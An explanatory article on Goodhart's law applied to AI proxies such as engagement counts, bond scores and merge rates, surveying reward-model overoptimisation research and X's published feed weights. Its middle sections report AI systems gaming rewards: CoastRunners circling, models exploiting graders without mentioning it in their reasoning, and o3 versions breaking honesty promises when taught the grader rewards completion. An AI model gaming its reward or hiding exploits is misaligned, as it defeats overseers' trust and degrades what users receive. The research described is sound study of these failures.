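# How optimising engagement, bond scores and acceptance rates drifts from what users and projects need

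## Why a useful measure can fail once it is optimised

Companies that build AI systems usually train them, and choose between versions, using signals that a computer can count. A social network counts clicks and replies. Chatbot makers track messages sent, time spent and the share of users who come back after a week. The maker of a programming assistant can log how often programmers keep the code it suggests. Each of these signals is a *proxy*, a stand-in for an *underlying good* that is harder to measure, such as a user's benefit or the needs of a software project.

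The operator of a feed, the ranked stream of posts on a site such as X, wants to show readers what interests them but cannot observe interest directly, so it counts replies. People reply to posts that annoy them as well as posts that interest them, and both kinds of reply raise the count equally. A companion chatbot, an app that offers friendship or romance with an artificial character, may compute a *bond score*, shown as points, hearts or a relationship level, to represent how close the user and the character have become. The underlying good is the user's well-being, which can improve, stay the same or get worse as the points accumulate. The gap between measure and goal is easier to overlook in software. Programmers, and now AI agents, propose changes to a project through *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers either merge into the code or reject. A merge is decent evidence of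 useful work. But a project needs features that work and code that people can still understand in two years, and a busy maintainer's decision to merge cannot guarantee either.

All three proxies are reasonable at first. Problems start with optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting a system to raise its score on a proxy. *Optimisation pressure* is how far these adjustments have moved the system from its starting behaviour.

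### Goodhart's law

The problem is usually named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy. Around 1970 he worked at the Bank of England, where he helped to estimate how much money the public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this result as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, because if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could keep the system steady. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, though a narrower measure remained predictable. Goodhart attributes much of this to the end of the controls, which led banks to compete so fiercely for deposits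 that some customers could arguably borrow from a bank and redeposit the money at a profit. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart's law, in its original form, says that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by somebody who wants to use it for control (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" at a conference in Australia in 1975.

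Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). It holds that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the sentence most people know, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which described a tendency. A proxy that is only lightly optimised can stay useful for a long time.

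### What error alone does

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) distinguished four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later gave simple models of them. The four often occur together but differ in how much damage they can do.

Regressional failure requires only an imperfect proxy. Suppose that every post in a feed has some true value to the reader, G, and that its score is M = G + E. The error, E, is everything else that affects the score, such as the hour of posting, a spelling mistake that draws corrections, or luck. Suppose also that G and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. A post that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, because on average half of its score is error.

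Since the two parts have the same distribution, nothing about the total favours one over the other as its source, and on average each contributed half. The general formula gives the same answer:

expected G, given M = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) = 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5

So the post is probably good, but only half as far above average as its score suggests. About one in sixty posts with this score is actually worse than average. If the proxy were noisier, with an error variance of 4, the same score of 3 would imply an expected good of only 0.6.

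Noise of this kind cannot make a higher score predict less good, because the fraction in the formula always lies between 0 and 1. A post that scores 6 has an expected good of 3, so it is still a better bet than a post that scores 3. Garrabrant therefore calls the regressional type "by far the most benign" of the four and advises anyone who faces only this type to keep picking the option with the highest score. It is also the only type that nobody can avoid, because no proxy is exact. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, questions whether the regressional type belongs under Goodhart's law. The objection has some force, because the failure of Goodhart's money measure was much worse than a shortfall of half.

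The bell curve matters to this result. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model to examine how well the score tracks the good among the top-scoring items. When the error follows a bell curve, the correlation fades, but extremely slowly. When the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, the correlation at the top can turn negative. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors, and stricter selection loses gains already made. For a score that correlates at 0.99 with the good across all items, their rule of thumb is that heavy tails can make it counterproductive to keep fewer than the top 14%. Under a bell curve, their approximation puts the limit at roughly one item in fifty billion. A designer who has checked only the overall correlation cannot tell which of these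 situations applies.

Even when the error has a heavy tail, selecting by score does no worse on average than picking at random, though it may do no better, so long as the error is independent of the good. A better item is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given bar, so the items above the bar are on average no worse than the whole collection. Selection does harm only when the error is tied to the good, so that whatever raises the one lowers the other. If a design change adds 2 to the error and takes 1 from the good, the score rises by 1 and the user is worse off by 1, but any procedure that ranks changes by score will keep it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case, in which the error's tail is thickest where the good is lowest, and prove that the expected good then falls without limit as selection tightens. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives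 a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

### Where the harm comes from

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy has been observed to work. Suppose a chatbot maker finds that users who talk for twenty minutes report more help than users who leave after two. A model trained to prolong conversations might push some users to four hours a night, which is rare in the original data and may result from insomnia or compulsion. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the designer fits too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as the relation between wind speed and height does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. More data from the ordinary range may correct an overly simple rule but would not reveal a change in the relationship outside that range.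 Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

One sign of this failure is that the outcome the proxy stands for first improves as the proxy rises, then worsens while the proxy keeps rising, a stage known as *over-optimisation*. This is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in 19.3% of their experiments on small simulated tasks.

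In causal failure, the proxy and the good are correlated, but raising the proxy does not increase the good. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give one from chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. A model that learns to score answers may then give longer answers higher scores, and training against those scores produces longer answers that are no better. The operator can also raise a bond score directly. For example, an app can raise its bond scores by awarding double affection points at weekends, without changing anyone's well-being.

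Causal failure can occur even when the designer has understood the system correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a model of wind speeds that may be accurate until somebody builds enough windmills to slow the wind. Similarly, what people see in a feed affects what they come to like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a very simple recommender whose suggestions shift the user's preferences, and found that optimising the measure could become harmful even in this simple case. A test on stored data would miss the effect, because the data come from users whom the new recommender had not yet influenced.

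In the adversarial type, other people manipulate the measure for their own ends. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes marketplaces for fake reviews and fake followers, which exist because recommendation systems respond to such signals. Hennessy and Goodhart model how much manipulation to expect when a scoring formula is public. In the simplest version, shifting an input by an amount a costs a person c × a²/2, and the formula gives that input a weight b. The most profitable shift is then b/c, which inflates the score by b²/c. A feed operator who doubles the weight on replies can therefore expect each manipulator to fake twice as many replies and the resulting inflation to quadruple.

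An adversary can be an insider who commits no fraud. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects among their adversarial cases, named after a story, possibly apocryphal, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A contributor whose standing depends on merged pull requests can split one sensible change into five small ones without breaking any rule. The AI model under training could in principle be an adversary too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

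### Three places where a proxy enters a product

A measure is optimised most directly when it serves as the training reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can be a simple record of what happened, such as whether the user replied. For chatbots, it more often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train to predict people's ratings or behaviour. In the standard form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a sample of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. They then train the chatbot against the reward model, which can score far more answers than people could read.

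Each of these steps can introduce *reward misspecification*, a reward that does not match what its designer wanted. What benefits a user over a month may differ from what a rater likes on first reading, and the reward model only approximates the rater's judgement. Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising against a learned reward changes the mix of outputs, so a reward model that was accurate on its original examples can still steer training towards the wrong behaviour. This is extremal failure, because training itself moves the outputs towards cases where the reward model is least accurate.

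Companies can also use a proxy to decide which version of a product to ship. They usually do this with an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the results strong evidence of how a version affects whatever the company measured, but not of whether users benefited. If version B raises the number of messages per user by 5%, people may have found it more helpful, or they may have needed an extra question to get the same answer. Google similarly treated hours watched on YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were with the videos, as Thomas and Uminsky recount. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, has argued that this rewarded conspiracy theories, since a viewer who believes that all other media lie will keep watching. Tests also favour effects that appear quickly. Clicks arrive within seconds, while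 a loss of trust may take years and have many causes.

A single A/B test applies little optimisation pressure because it only picks between a few candidates, but over a long series of tests the pressure adds up to a lot. If a company shipped whichever version held users longest at every release, it could end up with a system optimised for engagement (clicks, messages, time spent) even if it never used engagement as a training reward.

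Finally, a company may show the number to users as a goal. A companion app displays a relationship level with a bar that fills up, and a code-hosting site shows a contributor's tally of merged changes. Users then do the optimising, and the product can drift without any further training. Thomas and Uminsky give the bank Wells Fargo as a cautionary case, though there it was staff who chased the target. Managers treated the number of products per customer as a measure of lasting customer relationships and pressed employees hard to raise it, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. A user who sends a chatbot ten messages before bed to reach the next level harms nobody else, but in the company's records those messages look the same as ten that the user wanted to send. If the company then uses that message count in its next A/B test or round of training, it will be optimising for a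 habit that its own display created.

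## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The operator of a real product can record a proxy every day but rarely has a matching record of the benefit it stands for, so it cannot tell when the two diverge. Researchers therefore build tasks in which they can measure both. They train on the proxy, use the true reward only for evaluation, and track both as optimisation pressure rises.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes the best-known early case. Their agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered in circles to hit them, while its boat caught fire and rammed other boats. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

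In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt examined how such failures change as agents become more capable. They built faulty proxies by hand for several simulated environments. Karwowski and colleagues note that most of these proxies led to *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In one traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true reward is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged as intended. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down, even though the waiting car made no progress. The true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, so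 a developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning.

### A model in place of human judges

For a chatbot, the true reward would be people's judgement of its answers, but collecting enough judgements to trace a whole curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which one the gold model scored higher, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

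The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n selection*. Best-of-n works without changing the language model. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

The experiments measured optimisation pressure using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the system now gives. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the system now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 200 attempts, it is log 200, or about 5.3. The distance d is the square root of this divergence.

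Best-of-n has a simple formula for the divergence, because only the ranking of answers matters. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has density n × u^(n − 1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The original density is 1, so the divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n − 1)) over the winners. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average works out at −1/n. Hence:

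KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Four draws give a divergence of 0.64, a thousand give 5.9, and sixty thousand give only 10.0.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score, measured from the average of the unoptimised model, closely followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β governs how quickly the climb slows. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, so a developer who goes twice the best distance loses the entire gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 draws per prompt, and the score returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β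 − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Both the best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves are fits to data, with no theory behind them. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. The researchers also found no simple formula that fitted the proxy scores.

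Larger proxy models delayed the decline. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the traffic experiment might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable of much strategic behaviour.

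Developers often guard against over-optimisation with a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward in proportion to how far the model has moved. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. It halted the model sooner, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. The proxy score at that distance was higher with the penalty, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would have wrongly concluded that the penalty improved the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

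A single distance limit also cannot work for every method, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same effect, good or bad. A model can also move a long way without changing anything that affects the reward, or exploit a flaw in the reward with a very small change.

The formula for reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate how much fresh human feedback helps. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal legs and train a new reward model on new judgements before each one. Each leg then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k legs add up to d(α − β log d + β log k), so the extra rounds add βd log k. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up, but they did not test it experimentally.

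The larger limitation is that the gold model represents only the people who label a real reward model's data, so the experiment does not measure the gap between what labellers choose and what is good for users. The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since all are GPT-3 models, and shared errors would not show up as a decline in the gold model's score.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes later work that qualifies these results. In 2025, Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula for best-of-n is in general an upper limit. The same year, Khalaf and colleagues showed that when a system selects among its own answers, the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

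### Five possible answers

Wahi constructs an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a system can give only five answers to a prompt. Each answer has a starting probability, a true reward, and a score from each of two faulty proxies.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
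| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before any optimisation, the average true reward is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.035 × 0.4 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.3085. Proxy A's scores are close to the true reward for the three common answers but far too high for the two rare ones. Proxy B's scores are close for every answer except answer 1, which is worthless and already makes up half of the output.

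Under best-of-n, the chance that each answer wins follows directly from the starting probabilities. With eight draws and proxy A, answer 3 wins if all eight draws come from answers 1 to 3 and at least one of them is answer 3. The probability is 0.96^8 − 0.80^8, or 0.55. The same calculation for the other answers, and for other values of n, gives these averages:

| Draws (n) | Proxy A score | True reward under A | Proxy B score | True reward under B |
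|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, selection at first replaces the worthless answer 1 with answers 2 and 3, and the true reward more than doubles. Past eight draws, answers 4 and 5 appear often enough to displace answer 3. Under proxy B, the true reward never rises, because the proxy overrates the most common answer and even two draws make that answer more common.

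Wahi also examines an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. Under proxy A, the true reward peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.398 by λ = 20, while under proxy B it again falls from the start. A third method, a rough stand-in for editing a system's written instructions, can shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern and up to a limit. That limit protects against proxy A, where the true reward ends at 0.603, but under proxy B the true reward still drops to 0.042.

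A routine check before optimisation would have flagged proxy B but not proxy A. Across the system's ordinary output, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, because the answers it misjudges make up only 4% of that output. Proxy B's correlation is −0.43, so even a small sample of reliably rated answers would expose it. Proxy A still fails, but late, after a period in which optimisation really improves the system.

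In this example, a limit on divergence chosen to suit proxy A would do nothing about proxy B. Under proxy A, the true reward peaks at a divergence of about 1.1. Under proxy B, selection can never push the divergence past log 2, or about 0.69, because answer 1 starts with a probability of one half, and at that point the true reward has fallen to zero. Wahi does give a guarantee that holds for any proxy whose errors all lie within a range of width M. Optimisation can increase such a proxy's average overestimate by at most M × √(KL/2). For proxy B at a divergence of 0.69, this allows an increase of 0.56, and the actual increase is 0.46.

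These numbers are invented, so they don't measure how often deployed systems fail. But Wahi also cites a production case in which an automated process repeatedly revised a system's instructions to get more approval from an AI judge. One revision raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

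### When to expect a decline

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall in reinforcement learning. In a simplified case, a chatbot's answers have a maximum length, divided between checked facts, x, and pleasant phrasing, y, so that x + y is at most 1. The true benefit to the user is 2x + y, but raters reward x + 2y. Training starts from empty answers and moves in the direction that raises ratings fastest, adding two units of phrasing for every unit of facts. Users benefit from both, so the benefit and the rating rise together until answers reach the maximum length at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, where the benefit is 1.33 and the rating 1.67. From there, ratings can rise only if phrasing replaces facts. Training continues to x = 0 and y = 1, which raises the rating to 2 and cuts the benefit to 1.

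A realistic task has many such limits. Each time training reaches a new one, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The risk grows as training goes on, because after each turn the same amount of movement raises the proxy by less.

Their rule for stopping early is also based on that shrinking gain. Each reward can be represented by an arrow in the direction that raises it fastest. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the chatbot example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the proxy's arrow has length 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain per unit of movement drops from 2.24 to 0.71 when the length runs out, so the rule stops training at that point. A developer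 who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees would have a threshold of 0.58 and would keep training while the true reward declined.

Karwowski and colleagues had seen a decline in about a fifth of their simulated cases, and the rule prevented every one. However, it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss is so large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall, even if most of them would have kept rising. In the chatbot example, it stops optimisation at a benefit of 1.33, when answers made entirely of facts would reach 2. The rule also requires an estimate of the angle, which a developer can get only from an independent measurement of the true reward, such as expert judgement on a sample.

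Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that no useful proxy can be guaranteed safe to optimise without a stopping rule, whatever the environment and the true reward. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. The chatbot's rating is hackable, because swapping some facts for the same amount of phrasing raises the rating and lowers the benefit. Such a swap exists wherever two rewards weigh things in different proportions and behaviour can vary freely. The exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that gives every behaviour the same score. The theorem is about which behaviours are possible, and training may never reach the harmful ones, so it is consistent with a decline in only a fifth of the simulations.

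For systems that select among many candidates, the distribution of errors matters more than geometry. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied heavy-tailed errors, which make the highest scores misleading. An item of low value needs a larger error to reach a given cutoff, and heavy-tailed errors that exceed a high cutoff tend to exceed it by a wide margin. The worst items above the cutoff therefore tend to have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that if true value has a heavier tail than the errors, the top scores come mostly from outstanding items, and the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

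Independence is hard to defend when a system influences the people it serves. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender, the user has a fixed underlying preference, represented by the number 0.2. The recommender shows items, also numbers, and after each one the user asks for something higher or lower. The request reflects both the user's own preference and everything the recommender has shown so far, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe as a form of addiction. The designer has to choose how large a step the recommender takes in response.

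The designer tests each step size on a model of the user in which the underlying preference carries as much weight as 50 items. For the actual user it carries the weight of only 5, so past recommendations outweigh it much sooner. Across 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, satisfaction scores in the test and in actual use had a correlation of 0.8. The step size that scored highest in the test, with 61,099, scored only 986 with the actual user. Another step size would have scored 56,539 with that user.

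The collapse is this large partly because of the scoring. A round earns up to 100,000 points if the item matches the user's current wish almost exactly, but only about 100 if it misses by 0.1, so a few near-perfect rounds decide the total. Because the score measures closeness to what the user wants at that moment, a user whose wishes have drifted towards whatever the feed supplies counts as satisfied. Even the "true" score would therefore miss some of the harm that addiction can do. The authors call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

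### Large models and their graders

Large language models now exploit faulty rewards in many kinds of task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings, five of which involve no programming, where a model can score highly through actions the designer did not intend. Every model tested took such actions at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest.

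*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) measured both the proxy and the true reward on three tasks. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded the model for following the hint. In the second, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible objections to each link. The grader read the objections too, so an honest list could lower the model's score. In the third, the proxy rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. As a second language model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to raise the proxy score, reward hacking generally increased and the true reward generally fell. In these runs the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for exploits, so the results show that optimisation can find exploits,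 but not how often it does so unprompted.

The rewritten instructions usually described the exploit in plain language. When Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning instead, models that exploited the reward often did not mention the exploit in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The tasks were simple enough for a model to exploit without written reasoning, so models were more likely to leave the exploit out than they would be on a long problem.

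A model can also learn to aim at the grader's approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended goal act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To change these beliefs, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, further trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, for example, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other set reverses the two. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader matter. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would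 have been less reliable, since a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete the task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

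A comparison on 14 programming tests provides evidence against the explanation that later versions simply take any document more seriously. The documents taught the models about conflicting style preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Later versions sided increasingly with the grader against other parties, but their behaviour changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the model lacked the safety training that a released product would have. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

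The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted may not hold for models that manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the late o3 version comes closer to doing so than the models they studied. Its written reasoning often identified the conflict between the promise and the reward. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, while a trick that exploits one grader's flaw may be useless on the next task.

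This complicates the usual remedy for a faulty proxy, which is to add training examples where the proxy and the true goal diverge and to reward the right behaviour on them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can also do well on the new examples by correctly predicting what the grader will now reward. It then earns full reward, so nothing in training pushes it to change the strategy that produced the answer.

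## X's feed: when a reply is counted as interest

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the formula that orders its main feed, including which actions count and how heavily. To find out what users gained from the posts, researchers had to ask them about their values or about the posts themselves.

### How a prediction becomes a place in the feed

Each X user has two feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows. In "For You", the default, software picks and orders posts from both those accounts and ones the user doesn't follow.

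The software first gathers a few thousand candidates. In X's own description of the code, a component called Thunder supplies posts from followed accounts, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the network. Phoenix, which borrows its design from xAI's language model Grok, then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, block its author and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the code, counts about sixty such predictions per post. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

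score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + …

The feed ranks posts by score after some adjustments. For example, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and if an author has posted eight times that morning, each successive post loses more. The user gets 35 posts.

The sum has no term for whether the reader would be glad to have seen the post. More accurate predictions would not fix this, because a correctly predicted angry reply still raises the post's score.

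The weights first became public on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* quotes an earlier reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it, which probably explains the difference.

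X published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised it (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The release showed that X still ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. The weights followed on 13 August, according to a report in the Russian trade press (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). A like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had dropped to 5. Copying a post's link, usually to send it to somebody outside X, had the largest positive weight, at 20. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

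Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers corrected them the next day in a note added to the code. The weights apply to the chance that this viewer will report or like the post, not to counts of past reports or likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would never affect the order of posts. The same reasoning partly justifies X's reply weight. Replies are much rarer than likes, so if both had the same weight, replies would barely affect the order.

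### A liked post and an irritating one

An example with invented probabilities shows how the weights can affect a post's score. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph. The model predicts a 20% chance that the reader will like it and a 0.5% chance that they will reply. Post B is a stranger's insult about the reader's home city. The model predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, which would be rude. All other predictions are zero.

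| Rule | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.168 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.415 |
| August 2026 weights | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.160 |
| August 2026, with the discount for strangers | 0.125 | 0.75 × 0.160 = 0.120 |

The reader is ten times as likely to like A as B, yet B scores much higher under the 2023 weights and slightly higher under the newer ones. The discount for strangers puts A just ahead, but that may not last, because Phoenix uses the reader's recent behaviour. If a few rude replies raise the predicted chance of a reply to B from 3% to 4%, B's discounted score rises to 0.158 and again exceeds A's.

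The reader could stop this by tapping "not interested". Even before the discount, a predicted chance of about one in 1,200 that they will tap it is enough to lower B's score to A's. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people steer the feed away from what they do not want. But this depends on annoyed readers using the button. If someone argues with a post and never taps "not interested", the model gets plenty of evidence of engagement but no sign that the post annoyed them.

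### What people reply to

How much this matters depends on how often people reply to posts they dislike. To find out, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They recruited the participants in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded both the "Following" and the "For You" feed, and filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism.

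The researchers then scored the posts for the same 19 values. The "Following" feed is roughly what a user has asked for, so comparing the two feeds shows what the algorithm promotes or holds back. If the algorithm served people's values, it would promote posts expressing the values they rate highly.

Posts from followed accounts generally reflected users' stated values, but across the sample, users' values correlated negatively with the values in posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify. According to the team's own account in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the algorithm was generally most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable, protecting nature, and concern for people far away.

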